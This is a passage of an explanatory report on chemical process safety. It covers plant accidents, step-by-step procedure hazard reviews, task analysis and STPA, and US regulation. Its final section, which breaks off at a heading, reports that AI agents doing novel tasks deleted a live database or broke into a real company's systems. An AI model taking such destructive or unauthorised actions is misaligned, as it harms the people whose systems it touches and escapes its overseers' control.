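The error was much like the one at Illiopolis. In both cases, a worker mistook one piece of equipment for another that looked the same, and opened the one that was not safe to open. The CSB says such releases occur regularly, yet when it published its report in February 2026, refining and chemical processing had no industry standard for marking equipment that a crew is about to open. Utilities and health care have marking standards and have reduced their errors with them.

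An idle column exploded at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, in 2002, injuring three workers. Nobody was working on the column at the time. Operators thought they had isolated it from steam, but steam was leaking in and heating about 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, a raw material for dyes and rubber, that remained inside. The chemical slowly decomposed until the column exploded. The CSB found that the plant lacked an effective system for evaluating hazards and for sharing safety information between its operations. As at Geismar, people relied on closed valves to keep idle equipment safe and didn't know what was happening inside it.

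### Sorting the gaps

These eight accidents can't show how often hazard reviews fail, because investigators start from accidents that happened and seldom record the ones a review prevented. If Borden had locked up the air hose in 1992, and a worker had later gone to the wrong reactor and given up when the valve wouldn't open, there would have been no accident to investigate.

A missing review is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bridges and Marshall estimate that perhaps more than 80 per cent of plants and projects don't analyse non-routine operation at all. If so, about 80 per cent of plants that have accidents would lack such an analysis even if it did nothing to prevent accidents. Cases in which a team made a specific recommendation are more persuasive, because we can compare the recommendation with what later failed. The recommendations concerned the hose involved in the Illiopolis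 accident and the reboilers involved in the Geismar accident.

In the table, Formosa, Williams and Bayer each appear in four of the five rows. More step-by-step reviews would directly address only the problems in the first two rows. Addressing the other three would require completing the actions a review recommends, checking in the plant that safeguards are in use, and reviewing again when equipment, staffing or procedures change.

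| Gap | Clear examples | Less certain examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operation never reviewed | Formosa: reactor cleaning. Williams: tracing the blockage on the day of the accident | PEMEX: the permit covered the job but not its danger to people downwind |
| Only normal running reviewed | Ashland: analysis of the crude unit. Bayer: 1994 study | Husky: the method missed some shutdown hazards. BP Amoco: inadequate analysis of a tank used in startups and shutdowns |
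| Hazard found but not resolved | Formosa: air hose, 1992. Williams: missing pressure relief, 2006 and 2008 | Bayer: operators' access to alarm settings, 2005 |
| Safeguard assumed to work | Formosa: interlock, 1999. Williams: locked-open valves, 2011. Bayer: interlocks, 1994 and 2005 | First Chemical: operators relied on closed steam valves, though perhaps no review team did |
| Review overtaken by a change | Williams: valves in use before the change review. Husky: new way of venting during shutdown | Formosa: removal of group leaders. Bayer: new control system, though operators already bypassed interlocks on the old one |

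## What does step-by-step review find, and why is it often skipped?

Teams that go through a plant's procedures step by step often find serious hazards that an equipment-based review of the same plant missed. Fixing some of those hazards requires new hardware, not just better wording in the procedures. But almost all the evidence comes from people who sell or use the method, and it consists of recommendations rather than accidents avoided. Most companies still skip these reviews, which take days or weeks of meetings and need accurate procedures. US federal rules don't explicitly require them.

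### Phillips Pasadena

In 1989, workers at the Phillips 66 plastics works in Pasadena, Texas, were clearing a blocked settling leg, a pipe in which polyethylene particles collect as they leave the reactor. The reactor kept running during the job. Mistakes led to a disaster that killed at least 23 people, injured hundreds and destroyed all three polyethylene plants, at an estimated cost of $1.4 billion.

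OSHA had no process safety rule yet, so it cited Phillips under employers' general duty to protect their workers. According to Bridges and Marshall, OSHA faulted the company for not analysing how design changes affected operators or what errors operators were likely to make. A 1991 settlement required new hazard analyses led by an independent consultant, who was Bridges, then at another firm. He, Phillips and OSHA agreed that the team should review the equipment and also go through the procedures step by step.

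The team first reviewed the equipment, covering about 200 sections in 3.5 weeks. It then spent 2.5 weeks, at 40 hours a week, on the procedures for startup, shutdown and online maintenance. These included about 700 steps that changed the state of the plant, and the team applied seven guide words to each, averaging just under nine minutes a step. If the equipment meetings also ran for 40 hours a week, the team averaged about 42 minutes a section, while the Bayer team that the CSB blamed for haste spent nearly two hours. The sections at Phillips may have been smaller, so time per section is a poor way to compare reviews.

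In one error the team considered, an operator misunderstands a colleague who did the earlier steps, goes to the wrong reset panel, and flips a switch there instead of the right one. Some of the team's recommendations made such errors less likely. Many others changed the hardware, by adding interlocks or fitting larger relief valves, and in a couple of cases engineers redesigned a section of the plant.

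*Lessons Learned from Scenarios Found during PHA* (Bridges and Bridges, 2020) reports that the team recommended about 15 per cent more safety instrumented functions solely for non-routine operation. These functions are automatic protective actions, such as shutting a valve at high pressure. It also reports that Phillips resized 7 per cent of the relief valves in the polyethylene plants, because the largest release they might have to handle could occur only during startup.

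To meet another term of the settlement, analysts carried out a human reliability analysis of clearing a settling leg, which estimates the chance that someone makes a mistake and that nothing corrects it in time. They drew a tree in which each branch was an action done correctly or wrongly, as analysts do for nuclear reactors. They concluded that a repeat of the 1989 accident was less likely than dying on the drive to work, as long as Phillips maintained three independent safeguards in the new design.

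The reliability analysis led to almost no further changes, which Bridges and Marshall take as confirmation that the step-by-step review had already found what mattered. This confirmation is weak because the analysts studied only one task, already known to be dangerous, and so couldn't have discovered what the team had missed in the other procedures. The result also depends on the safeguards staying in service, and the operators at Bayer bypassed theirs.

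### ExxonMobil's method

ExxonMobil began reviewing procedures partly because its repeated equipment-based HAZOPs were finding less and less. Ostrowski and Keim report in Chemical Processing that findings drop significantly after two or three rounds. This drop does not necessarily mean that few hazards remain, because a team that asks the same questions every five years will find less each time, even if other questions would still reveal a great deal. ExxonMobil therefore requires a HAZOP of transient operations after the second round.

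The method saves time by setting aside the less dangerous material early:

1. **Procedures.** The team leader, an operator and a process engineer pick out the activities that could cause a serious release. The full team then adjusts the list, using past incidents, near misses and employees' concerns. It also asks about risky jobs that have no written procedure.
2. **Sequences.** The team divides each chosen procedure into groups of related steps and asks whether a deficiency in a group could have serious consequences. If not, someone marks the group with a highlighter and the team moves on.
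3. **Steps.** In the remaining groups, the team asks the same question about each step. It examines the dangerous ones in detail, with a list of 20 prompts to jog people's memories.

For the prompt "who", the team checks whether the procedure makes clear how many people a step needs. For "what", they check that it states the purpose of a series of steps, so that operators can adapt if conditions differ from what the writer expected. The same prompt helps the team notice missing steps, such as purging a large flare line with nitrogen before using it. "When" covers timing between crews. For example, one crew might still be preparing the flare line while another is already raising the pressure in equipment that may need it. "How long" applies to actions such as purging, which may be useless if they stop too soon.

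The team also walks through the unit for two to four hours, checking labels and whether operators can reach the valves they need. Ostrowski and Keim recommend including two operators on the team, preferably from different shifts, who can describe how crews actually do the work.

By 2010, more than 90 per cent of ExxonMobil's manufacturing sites had completed a first round of reviews. The company had analysed about 1,200 findings from 27 studies in late 2008, or about 44 per study. Ostrowski and Keim don't say how many of the findings were serious, or how many an equipment-based review would have produced anyway. The total probably includes many corrections to the text of the procedures, because ExxonMobil's teams try to improve a procedure as they review it. Bridges's teams mainly ask what happens when someone departs from it. These two kinds of finding aren't equivalent, so the average of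 44 is of little use for comparing the methods.

ExxonMobil doesn't sell the method, and it committed its own engineers and operators around the world to using it. This is good evidence that the company found the reviews useful, but not that the reviews prevented accidents.

### Ammonia, urea and ethylene plants

Several ammonia and urea plants in the Gulf come closer to providing a comparison, because their teams reviewed the equipment first and then reviewed selected procedures a few days later. According to Bridges and Marshall, the second review produced recommendations that the first had missed, including the advice on heating rates described earlier. Another recommendation was to have a second, independent level transmitter for the urea reactor. If the reactor overflowed into the adjacent high-pressure scrubber, the pressure could rise too high throughout that part of the plant.

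Bridges and Marshall acknowledge that the urea reactor could overflow in normal operation as well as during startup. An equipment-based review should therefore have caught the overflow under "high level". Some of what a step-by-step review finds may come from looking at the plant a second time.

Other hazards arise only from the order of steps. In January 2019, a team reviewed an ethylene plant in Jubail, Saudi Arabia, owned by United, an affiliate of the chemical company SABIC. Its refrigeration systems use liquid propylene and ethylene. Operators must fill each system with vapour to a set pressure before letting in any liquid. If the pressure is too low, the liquid boils at a much lower temperature and could chill the equipment to −40°C in one system and −89°C in the other. The equipment's carbon steel becomes brittle below −29°C. The plant had no safeguard against adding the liquid too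 soon, so the team recommended automatic valves that stay shut until several instruments show that the pressure is high enough.

"Out of sequence" leads straight to this hazard, which a team thinking about normal running may never consider, because the pressure is already high.

The same team found that during startup, only the control room operators could prevent a runaway reaction in the acetylene reactors. The operators could raise the temperature by no more than 1°C every five minutes, changing the settings by hand while watching for spikes. At that rate, heating a reactor by 60°C would take five hours. The team asked for automatic protection.

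The table shows what Bridges and Bridges report for three recent studies. The last column is their own estimate of the value of the accidents that the recommendations should prevent.

| Plant | Meeting time spent on procedures | Recommendations from procedures | Estimated share of risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United ethylene plant | 5 of 19 days | 42 of 122 (34%) | 80% |
| Large olefins unit, Jubail | About 3 of 12 weeks | 130 of 282 (46%) | 70–80% |
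| Chemanol formaldehyde plant | About 25% | Not reported | 50% |

At the United plant, the team made roughly eight recommendations per day on procedures and six per day on equipment. The difference was larger at the olefins unit, with about 43 per week on procedures and 17 on equipment. The United study was a repeat, so earlier teams may already have made the easier equipment recommendations. Many of United's 42 recommendations only changed the order or wording of steps, but 14 called for new or better safeguards against critical hazards. Those 14 are the better argument for the method, since rewording steps would not have dealt with those hazards.

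### How much do ordinary reviews miss?

Bridges and Marshall say that the usual reviews find only 5 to 10 per cent of the possible accident scenarios in startup, shutdown and online maintenance, but they publish no count to support this. In the same abstract, they say that such reviews miss "perhaps 70%" of these scenarios, which would mean they find 30 per cent. Bridges and Bridges repeated the lower figure in 2020, and they cite a 1994 article by Bridges and an industry guideline for most of their general claims.

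Nobody can calculate what share of possible accidents an equipment review finds without a complete list of those accidents. A workable substitute is the share of scenarios from a step-by-step review that the equipment team had already recorded. If the team had recorded 15 of 200 scenarios, that share would be 7.5 per cent. The published case studies count recommendations instead, but one recommendation may cover many scenarios or no new ones.

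The answer also depends on what counts as a scenario. In the earlier alkylation example, the team listed five ways for someone to get a step wrong, and for three of them the worksheet refers back to an entry in the equipment review, such as "high reaction rate". The equipment team had already found at least three of the five if a scenario means a type of accident, but may have missed all five if it means a particular mistake and its result. A share of 5 to 10 per cent is plausible only under this narrower definition.

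The narrower definition is still useful, because the safeguards often depend on the cause, as with the bypass leak that the flow reading would probably miss. No published evidence suggests that the usual review overlooks nine out of ten kinds of explosion, but a manager might think so after hearing that it misses 90 per cent of scenarios.

### Relief valves and dollars

Bridges and Marshall also say that reviews of non-routine operation have found about 3 to 6 per cent of relief valves "across the industry" to be too small. Phillips, at 7 per cent, is slightly above that range. The plants had either paid for such a review or been required to do one, so they aren't a random sample of the industry. The paper also doesn't give the number of valves.

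This is still among the better claims for the method, because another engineer can check it by calculating how much vapour a startup error would generate and how much the valve can release. People might disagree about whether the error is likely enough to design for, but not much about the arithmetic. In a plant with 200 relief valves, 3 to 6 per cent would be 6 to 12 valves that couldn't protect their vessels in the worst case.

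The financial estimates are much weaker. Bridges and Bridges value the risk reduction from reviewing procedures at about $200 million for the United plant and more than $300 million for the olefins unit. They don't show the calculation, but such figures normally come from multiplying the cost of an accident by the estimated fall in its probability. Suppose a team thinks a $1 billion explosion has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, and that an interlock would cut this to 1 in 5,000. The saving is then about $20 million a year. Nobody can tell from a single plant whether the original chance was really 1 in 50 or 1 in 500, but at 1 in 500 the saving is less than $2 million a year.

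Some claims also go further than the data. Bridges and Bridges say that recommendations from reviewing procedures "often" reduce risk five times as much as the other recommendations do. In their own three cases, they accounted for 50 to 80 per cent of the total risk reduction, or one to four times as much as the others. Process Improvement Institute, the consultancy where both work, puts the top of the range at 85 per cent in its promotional material and says the benefit is more than 1,000 times the cost.

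Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of procedure reviews and equipment reviews. A fair test would use two similar teams on the same unit. After an ordinary equipment review, one team would spend five more days on equipment while the second team spent five days on procedures. Independent engineers would then judge the new findings without knowing which team had made them. This would separate the effect of the method from that of extra time. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures*, a 2013 conference paper, provides guidelines, templates and examples for procedure reviews.

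Comparing accident rates would be harder still, because it would require counting startups as well as accidents. In Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (2024), Trish Kerin, a process safety specialist then at the Institution of Chemical Engineers, said she wasn't aware of anyone who keeps general statistics on startups or shutdowns. She still recommends a separate risk assessment for transient operations.

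The examples are specific enough to show that teams reviewing procedures step by step find real hazards that other teams missed. The number of accidents this prevents is unknown, and Illiopolis and Geismar showed that recommendations help only when someone carries them out properly.

### Why companies skip it

According to Bridges and Marshall, companies usually say that reviewing procedures takes too long. Bridges and Marshall reply that the equipment review takes too long and leaves no time for anything else. They think a complete review should spend about 65 per cent of its time on normal operation and 35 per cent on other modes of operation.

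The direct cost of a step-by-step review is modest for a large plant. If seven people spent three weeks on the procedures of an olefins unit, the review would take 840 hours. But the team needs experienced operators, and a plant has few of them. Taking them off their normal shifts may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

Teams can save time by using the two-word version instead of all seven guide words when the hazard is low enough. For simple or low-hazard tasks, which make up most of the procedures at a typical plant, Bridges and Marshall ask only once, for the whole task, what mistakes could cause a serious accident. They say new team leaders tend to analyse everything in too much detail. This may help explain why the method is known for being slow. They estimate that the two-word version would have shortened the Phillips procedure review from 2.5 weeks to less than two weeks with little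 or no loss of thoroughness, but nobody tested this.

Outdated procedures are another obstacle. A plant has to correct a badly inaccurate procedure before a team can review it, and many organisations don't regularly update their procedures for non-routine work. A plant that has neglected its procedures therefore has more work to do, although it may need the review more than a plant that keeps them current.

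Many companies also believe they already cover these operations. Bridges and Bridges estimate that about 80 per cent add a prompt such as "deviation during startup" to each section of an equipment-based review and consider the legal requirement met. Discussing the prompt takes a few minutes and leaves a written record that the team considered startup. But a startup involves many sections of the plant in a particular order, while the team looks at one section at a time. To find the refrigeration hazard at Jubail, someone would have to remember that vapour must go in before liquid, without the procedure in front of them.

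### What the rules require

The federal process safety rule, which OSHA issued in 1992, covers human factors in general terms but doesn't tell companies to go through their procedures. OSHA had been more specific in a 1988 instruction, which said an analysis of human error should cover what happens if someone fails to perform a task or performs it incorrectly. This is essentially the two-word method. An internal OSHA document from 1993 also described a procedure analysis as evaluating the risk of skipping steps or doing them wrong.

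OSHA has sometimes enforced the broader reading. In November 1992, it cited a company for a serious violation because its analyses left out errors by control room operators, mistakes in opening pipes and failures to isolate equipment. The Ashland citation followed a year later. Even so, many companies have argued that OSHA never told them to review procedures for non-routine work. Bridges and Marshall answer that OSHA never told them to limit their reviews to normal operation either. Both statements are true, but companies have a reason to prefer the first, because skipping these procedures saves several weeks of meetings.

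EPA has a parallel rule to protect the public and the environment as well as workers. Bridges and Marshall quote EPA as wanting the analysis to examine equipment, systems and procedures "in a systematic, step-by-step way". This wording explicitly includes procedures, but "step-by-step" seems to describe how the team should work, so a company could comply without applying guide words to every step of a procedure.

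The clearest guidance is a voluntary section that CCPS added in 2008 to the third edition of its *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*. It calls for teams to analyse every mode of operation and explains when and how to review procedures step by step. The guidance is not fully independent of the method's promoters, since AIChE advertises its paid course as taught by the section's author. After the Bayer explosion, the CSB told the company to follow the section in its hazard analyses and to examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards. By 2016, about 20 per cent of the largest chemical, petrochemical and refining companies had adopted step-by-step analysis, according to Bridges and Marshall.

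Contra Costa County in California goes further than the federal government. Its Industrial Safety Ordinance explicitly requires plants to analyze the hazards of their procedures. County auditors check whether the company considered steps being missed or done out of order, and whether enough people would be available to do the task as written.

The county has only about ten major facilities, too few for a good test of whether such a requirement works. If each had a major accident once every 20 years, there would be five in a decade on average. If the reviews halved the rate, there would be two or three, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

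Federal rules are unlikely to become more specific soon. OSHA listed its planned revision of the process safety rule as a long-term action in September 2025. The law firm Orr & Reno reports the same status in the 2026 agenda, which means OSHA expects to take no regulatory action on it within 12 months.

In February 2026, EPA proposed to cut back a 2024 rule and bring its programme closer to OSHA's (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). The summary of changes doesn't mention operating modes or the review of procedures, so the general duty to analyse hazards would presumably stay the same. The proposal would change the rules on documenting recommendations that a company declines, and at Illiopolis, unfinished recommendations mattered at least as much as missing reviews. EPA later extended the comment period to 11 May. Before the proposal appeared, the agency expected to publish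 a final rule in late 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

EPA says it wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that its current standards have reduced accidental releases or would reduce them. A federal requirement for step-by-step review would have trouble passing that test today. Companies that use the method could supply some of the missing data by publishing how many startups they perform and how many end in a release, before and after the reviews.

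## What does step-by-step review miss even when done well?

In a step-by-step review, a team asks what could happen if someone departs from a written procedure. The team can therefore miss dangers that don't start with such a departure, such as a vessel that isn't empty when the job starts or a chemical that reacts when everyone thinks it can't. The team also usually considers only one mistake at a time. Most of these limits have a partial remedy. Two other methods, safety-critical task analysis and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), cover some of the remaining gaps, but there is very little evidence that either finds more hazards in startups, shutdowns or maintenance.

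### What crews really do

If crews do a job differently from the written procedure, the team doesn't review the job as it is actually done. The usual remedy is to include operators from different shifts because, as Clarke points out, their practices may differ.

Experienced operators may also fail to mention habits they no longer notice. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020), from a British professional body, recommends including less experienced staff for this reason. It also favours a "walk-through-talk-through", in which an operator goes to the equipment and explains each action and why it is done. This can reveal poor lighting or a hatch that is hard to open, and unlike watching the real job, it doesn't risk interrupting someone at a critical moment. Bridges and Marshall treat the walk as optional because someone should already have done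 it when checking the new procedure.

Operators may not want to admit to shortcuts in front of their managers. The Energy Institute suggests that managers promise there will be no repercussions, and that the team leader ask how the system could let people down rather than how a person failed. It says that where people often break the rules, analysing tasks is not enough, and the company may need a specialist review of its safety culture. A walk-through also shows how a rested person does the job while someone is watching, and a tired crew may do it differently at 3 a.m.

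### A false starting state

Before discussing Step 1, the team writes down the state it assumes the plant is in. If that assumption is wrong, the team can apply every guide word correctly and still predict the wrong consequences.

At Geismar, for example, a team reviewing the switch to the spare reboiler would probably have written that the spare was clean, shut off and full of nitrogen. Under "out of sequence", the team would have considered an operator opening the hot water valves before the process valves. Warming nitrogen gas in a closed vessel raises the pressure only modestly, so the team might have rated the mistake as minor. But the spare contained liquid propane, and the vessel burst when an operator made this mistake.

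A team can reduce this problem by treating each assumed condition as the result of an earlier step that someone may have skipped or done wrong. "The vessel contains only nitrogen" becomes "someone drained the vessel, filled it with nitrogen and kept the propane out", and each part of that could fail. The team could then add a step to test the contents. A safeguard that works whatever the vessel contains, such as the relief valves Williams fitted after the accident, is better still.

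### Twelve million pairs

At Phillips, the team applied seven guide words to about 700 steps. The number of single deviations, and of possible pairs of deviations, was therefore:

700 × 7 = 4,900

4,900 × 4,899 ÷ 2 ≈ 12 million

The team spent about 100 hours reviewing the single deviations, or 1.2 minutes each. At that pace, reviewing every pair of deviations would take nearly 120 years of 40-hour weeks. Using two guide words instead of seven would still leave about 980,000 pairs.

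Two mistakes in one startup are not rare. If a crew has a 1 in 100 chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, and mistakes are independent, it will make at least two in about 26 per cent of startups.

Most pairs of mistakes don't matter, because the two mistakes are unrelated. Some of the others have a single cause, such as operating the wrong device, so the review team finds them anyway. The team also partly allows for a second mistake when it lists safeguards. If three independent safeguards protect against the first mistake, a second mistake is unlikely to defeat all three.

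The team could also review only pairs of the most dangerous deviations. Choosing 50 would give 1,225 pairs, which would take about 25 hours to review. But this would leave out actions that are dangerous only in combination. At Geismar, the spare reboiler's process valves were normally shut, and opening the hot water would have been much safer with those valves open.

Reviewing pairs of mistakes that affect the same vessel would catch cases like this. If the 700 steps were spread evenly over 100 vessels, two guide words would give about 9,100 such pairs, which would take more than four weeks of meetings to review at the same pace. Most plants would have time to do this only for their most dangerous vessels.

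### Steps that begin with "check"

Bridges and Marshall tell teams not to analyse steps that begin with words such as "check", "verify" or "ensure", because these steps will appear anyway as safeguards against mistakes in other steps. They compare such steps to a relief valve, which a team doing an equipment-based review lists as a safeguard instead of analysing separately. The rule saves time, and teams usually miss little by following it.

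Step-by-step review can hide a problem when several steps depend on the same check. Suppose a team lists "operator verifies the level" as a safeguard for six different steps. Each step appears protected, but if the level gauge sticks, all six lose that protection at once. The worksheet doesn't show this shared dependence because the check has no row of its own.

The same thing can happen within one row. A team may list both an operator's check and a high-level alarm, each of which fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together 1 time in 100. If both use the same transmitter, and its faults cause most of their failures, they fail together almost 1 time in 10.

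Skipping a single check can also leave several safeguards not working, as when a supervisor at Texas City stopped the instrument checks before the startup. Under Bridges and Marshall's rule, the team would not ask what happens if someone skips that check.

A team could keep the rule and, at the end, count how many rows rely on each check, then analyse the few checks that appear most often. The Energy Institute provides suitable guide words, including "check omitted", "check incomplete" and "right check on wrong object". The last would cover an operator who correctly confirms that a valve is shut, but on the neighbouring vessel. The institute also treats testing automatic trips as a task worth analysing, because a technician may forget to switch the trip back on afterwards.

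### Interruptions, improvisation and work nearby

Reviewers apply guide words to each step, so they can miss hazards that arise between steps. If a crew goes home after Step 14 and leaves Step 15 to the next crew, no step has been skipped, but the plant may be in a state that is safe for ten minutes and dangerous for ten hours. A three-day startup with 12-hour shifts includes five handovers, and nobody knows in advance which steps they will fall between. The review team can mark the steps after which the plant can safely wait and list what the next crew needs to know at each one.

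Some jobs also fit poorly into a list of steps. *Critical task analysis* (2026), from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator NOPSEMA, describes tasks whose steps happen at the same time, repeat until some condition is met, or depend on what the worker finds. The Energy Institute gives the example of repairing a leaking gas main. A company that reviews only the final step, "clamp main", misses the decisions that make it safe or dangerous, such as whether to shut off the gas and whether to work in the same hole as the leak. The institute treats assessing the site and planning the repair as separate tasks, and looks for possible errors in each.

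Step-by-step review works only for problems someone has foreseen. When the supervisor at Geismar went out to find the cause of the falling water flow, he had no procedure that a team could have reviewed. After reviewing ammonia and urea plants in the Gulf, one team recommended troubleshooting guides for upsets such as failed control valves, stuck hand valves and contamination. Bridges and Marshall say that hazard analysis worksheets already contain 40 per cent of what such guides need, but don't explain how they arrived at the figure.

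A plant needs a rule about when to stop if a problem arises that no guide covers. Clarke recommends that companies never penalise operators who shut down a unit because the situation has become too unclear. The crew must then start the unit again, but stopping gives people time to review what they are about to do.

A review of one procedure also gives little information about other jobs nearby, such as the work downwind of the release at PEMEX. There are far fewer pairs of jobs to check than pairs of mistakes. Ten jobs on one day make 45 pairs, and someone with a map and the day's permits can quickly rule out most of them. A turnaround with 200 jobs makes 19,900 pairs, so that person would have to look mainly at jobs close together or on connected equipment.

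### Reactions that nobody expects

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a reactor explosion in June 2014 during a restart at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The plant had stopped briefly to replace the catalyst. Operators then warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, which reacted with the new catalyst and produced gas. An automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and this trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the explosion hit two people nearby with a pressure wave and burning catalyst pellets.

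The designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene couldn't react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had happened at other Shell plants without an explosion.

Safety specialists never reviewed the startup instructions at Moerdijk, so the accident doesn't show a good review failing. But a good review would probably have missed the reaction too. Under the guide word "more", the team would have discussed heating the reactor too much or too fast, and concluded that this couldn't cause a runaway reaction. The team might still have noticed that the automatic system could trap gas.

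One remedy is to simulate the process on a computer. *A dynamic HAZOP case study using the Texas City refinery explosion* (Isimite and Rubini, 2016) modelled the filling of the tower from the first feed until the explosion. In the simulation, heat from the liquid leaving the tower began to vaporise the feed at about 1:10 p.m. Few people would predict that draining an overfull tower could make it overflow, so a simulation could help a review team.

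Isimite and Rubini knew what had happened before they built the model, but a review team would have to think of simulating a tower with its outlet shut. They also doubt an earlier suggestion that simulation makes reviews quicker, because each alternative sequence takes considerable work. More importantly, a simulation includes only the physics and chemistry its builders put in. A model of the Moerdijk reactor built by people who thought the catalyst was inert would have shown no reaction.

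A laboratory test could have shown that the catalyst at Moerdijk reacted with ethylbenzene. Leveson suggests recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for changes that could make them false. If Shell had recorded "the catalyst does not react with ethylbenzene", a change in the catalyst's composition could have prompted a new test. Recording assumptions doesn't help when one seems so obvious that nobody thinks to write it down.

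### Findings that nobody acts on

Isimite and Rubini write that companies often give low priority to carrying out HAZOP recommendations because doing so takes time, money and staff. The Energy Institute advises giving every recommendation a deadline and a named person responsible for it, and monitoring how many are still open. It also advises asking the people who do the job whether the resulting change works as intended.

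Borden's team found the hazard at Illiopolis when it criticised the air hose in 1992, so the review method was not at fault, and a more thorough team could only have found the same hazard. At Moerdijk, by contrast, the hazard analysts didn't know about the reaction. An investigator can tell these two kinds of failure apart by checking whether the review's records mention the hazard that later caused the accident.

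The 2006 recommendation at Geismar failed partly in follow-up, because the company didn't check the result, and partly in the review itself, because the team had asked for something that didn't suit a spare.

A procedure may also change after the review. If a plant adds a bypass line and two new steps, even a good worksheet from the original review won't cover them. The team can fix this by reviewing the change, which may be quick because they need to look only at the new steps and any others they affect.

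### Safety-critical task analysis

Safety-critical task analysis examines how people do jobs that could cause a major accident or fail to limit one. UKOPA's *Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2025), a presentation from an association of British pipeline operators, sets out seven stages. Analysts identify the critical tasks, screen them, break each one into smaller actions using a walk-through, and look for possible errors. They then choose ways to reduce the risk, write a report and follow up the actions.

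The Energy Institute describes a screening scheme that scores tasks partly on how much they change how the plant operates and how far they involve defeating protective devices. Startups and maintenance would tend to score highly on both.

NOPSEMA gives a small example in which a worker replaces worn engine mounts during a crane's six-monthly service. The table restates part of it in plainer words.

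| Action | Possible error | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the mounts for wear | Miss the wear | Slip, through inattention or interruption |
| Position the new mount | Put the worn one back, or fit the new one incorrectly | Slip, through habit, inattention or interruption; or a lapse of memory |
| Set the torque wrench | Choose the wrong setting | Slip, through confusing similar things |
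| Tighten the bolts | Leave them too loose | Mistake, through following a rule that doesn't fit |

A team using guide words would probably find most of these errors too. The guide word "other than", for example, covers putting the worn mount back. But the team might not analyse the inspection, because it is a checking step.

Classifying the errors also affects the choice of remedy. The Energy Institute says training is unlikely to reduce slips and lapses much, but removing distractions could help considerably. For example, a worker who puts the old mount back after an interruption already knows which one is new. NOPSEMA suggests a mount designed to tolerate errors, photographs of the correct set-up and a check by someone else.

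Safety-critical task analysis looks for errors in much the same way as step-by-step review, so it is closer to a more careful version of that review than to a different method. The Energy Institute acknowledges that applying every guide word to every action would usually take too long, so analysts still have to decide what to leave out.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

In STPA, which Leveson developed at MIT, analysts start with a diagram of who or what controls the process and what information comes back, rather than with a list of steps. Each controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a model of the plant's current state, which may be wrong because a reading is false, late or missing.

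Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applied the method to a backup cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. If the main cooling fails, operators use hand-operated valves and a pump to add water to a pool of spent fuel. One part of the analysis went as follows:

1. **Loss and hazard.** The loss to prevent is melting fuel. It could happen if the water boiled down to the top of the fuel.
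2. **Control diagram.** The shift supervisor asks a field operator to connect a water source, and the field operator opens valves. Measurements of flow, pump pressure, and the pool's level and temperature come back.
3. **Unsafe actions.** For each action, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to do it at all, to do it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop too soon or continue too long. One result is that the field operator connects the wrong source.
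4. **Causes.** The operator connects the emergency tank although it is empty, because of wrong instructions, the wrong procedure or a wrong picture of the situation. If nobody notices, no water reaches the pool.

In a step-by-step review, the reviewers could easily assume that the tank is full at the start, and an operator who connected it would then be following the procedure correctly. STPA leads the analyst to ask why the operator believes the tank has water in it and what would correct that belief. The measurements that Koivisto lists don't include the tank's level, so the operators might not find out that it was empty until they started the pump.

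The analysis also covers correct actions that don't work. In another of Koivisto's scenarios, the operator makes the right connection, but the line contains air. During a severe accident, nobody can reach the valve that would release the air, and it wrecks the pump.

### Do these methods find more?

The evidence for safety-critical task analysis is mostly professional opinion. The Energy Institute says the first edition of its guidance led to reported improvements in safety and reductions in losses, but it gives no figures in the foreword where it mentions them. Clarke's argument about Geismar is also a judgement made after the accident.

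STPA has more direct evidence. Leveson describes a 2022 study in which Jamal and colleagues examined part of a fertiliser plant where a HAZOP had produced 436 actions. The HAZOP team had still missed the need to shut off a gas supply when a reactor tripped, and that omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that didn't know about the fire identified its causes and how to prevent it. That team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and took less than half the time.

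This result is impressive, but the comparison favored STPA. The plant had an accident that its HAZOP had missed, so on that accident STPA could only do better or equally badly. A fair test would also include plants where a HAZOP had found the important hazard, to see whether STPA found it too. The HAZOP also seems to have been a review of equipment, since its findings included conditions such as "no flow". The study therefore doesn't show whether STPA would do better than a review of procedures. Leveson has an interest in the method's success, though she acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist and that more are needed.

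Other results are less favourable to STPA. In *Hazard analysis*, Sultana, Okoh and colleagues (2019) compared STPA with HAZOP on the transfer of liquefied natural gas between ships. They concluded that STPA complements HAZOP, but cautioned that they had studied only one case. At Loviisa, Koivisto found that STPA identified all 40 equipment failures in the existing analysis and described operator errors in more detail. But STPA offered little benefit for the extra time it took, and it produced a long list of scenarios unranked by importance.

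*Using the STAMP Systems-Based Approach to Identify Hazards* (2022), a conference paper, argues that STPA suits startup and maintenance because analysts work from a control diagram instead of procedures or equipment drawings. Its abstract gives one example from maintenance and one from the response to an abnormal situation, but doesn't compare STPA with other methods. Nobody appears to have published a test of either supplement against a competent step-by-step review of the same startup.

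The nuclear specialists who discussed the Loviisa study with Koivisto found the control diagram the most useful part, because it combined information from many documents in one picture. A review team could draw such a diagram for a startup without doing the rest of the analysis. The team could then use it to ask what each operator would see if the plant were not in the state the procedure assumes.

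## What has gone wrong when AI agents did one-off work?

AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks through a series of actions on software, now do jobs whose exact sequence of steps nobody has followed before, such as moving a website to a new host or cleaning up after a failed change. In several documented cases, an agent doing such a job deleted a live database or broke into a real company's systems. Usually neither the agent nor the person in charge understood which systems the next action would affect. We can only infer what an agent "believed" from what it wrote and did, and what it wrote at the time is better evidence than its later explanations.

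### The wrong record at DataTalks.Club

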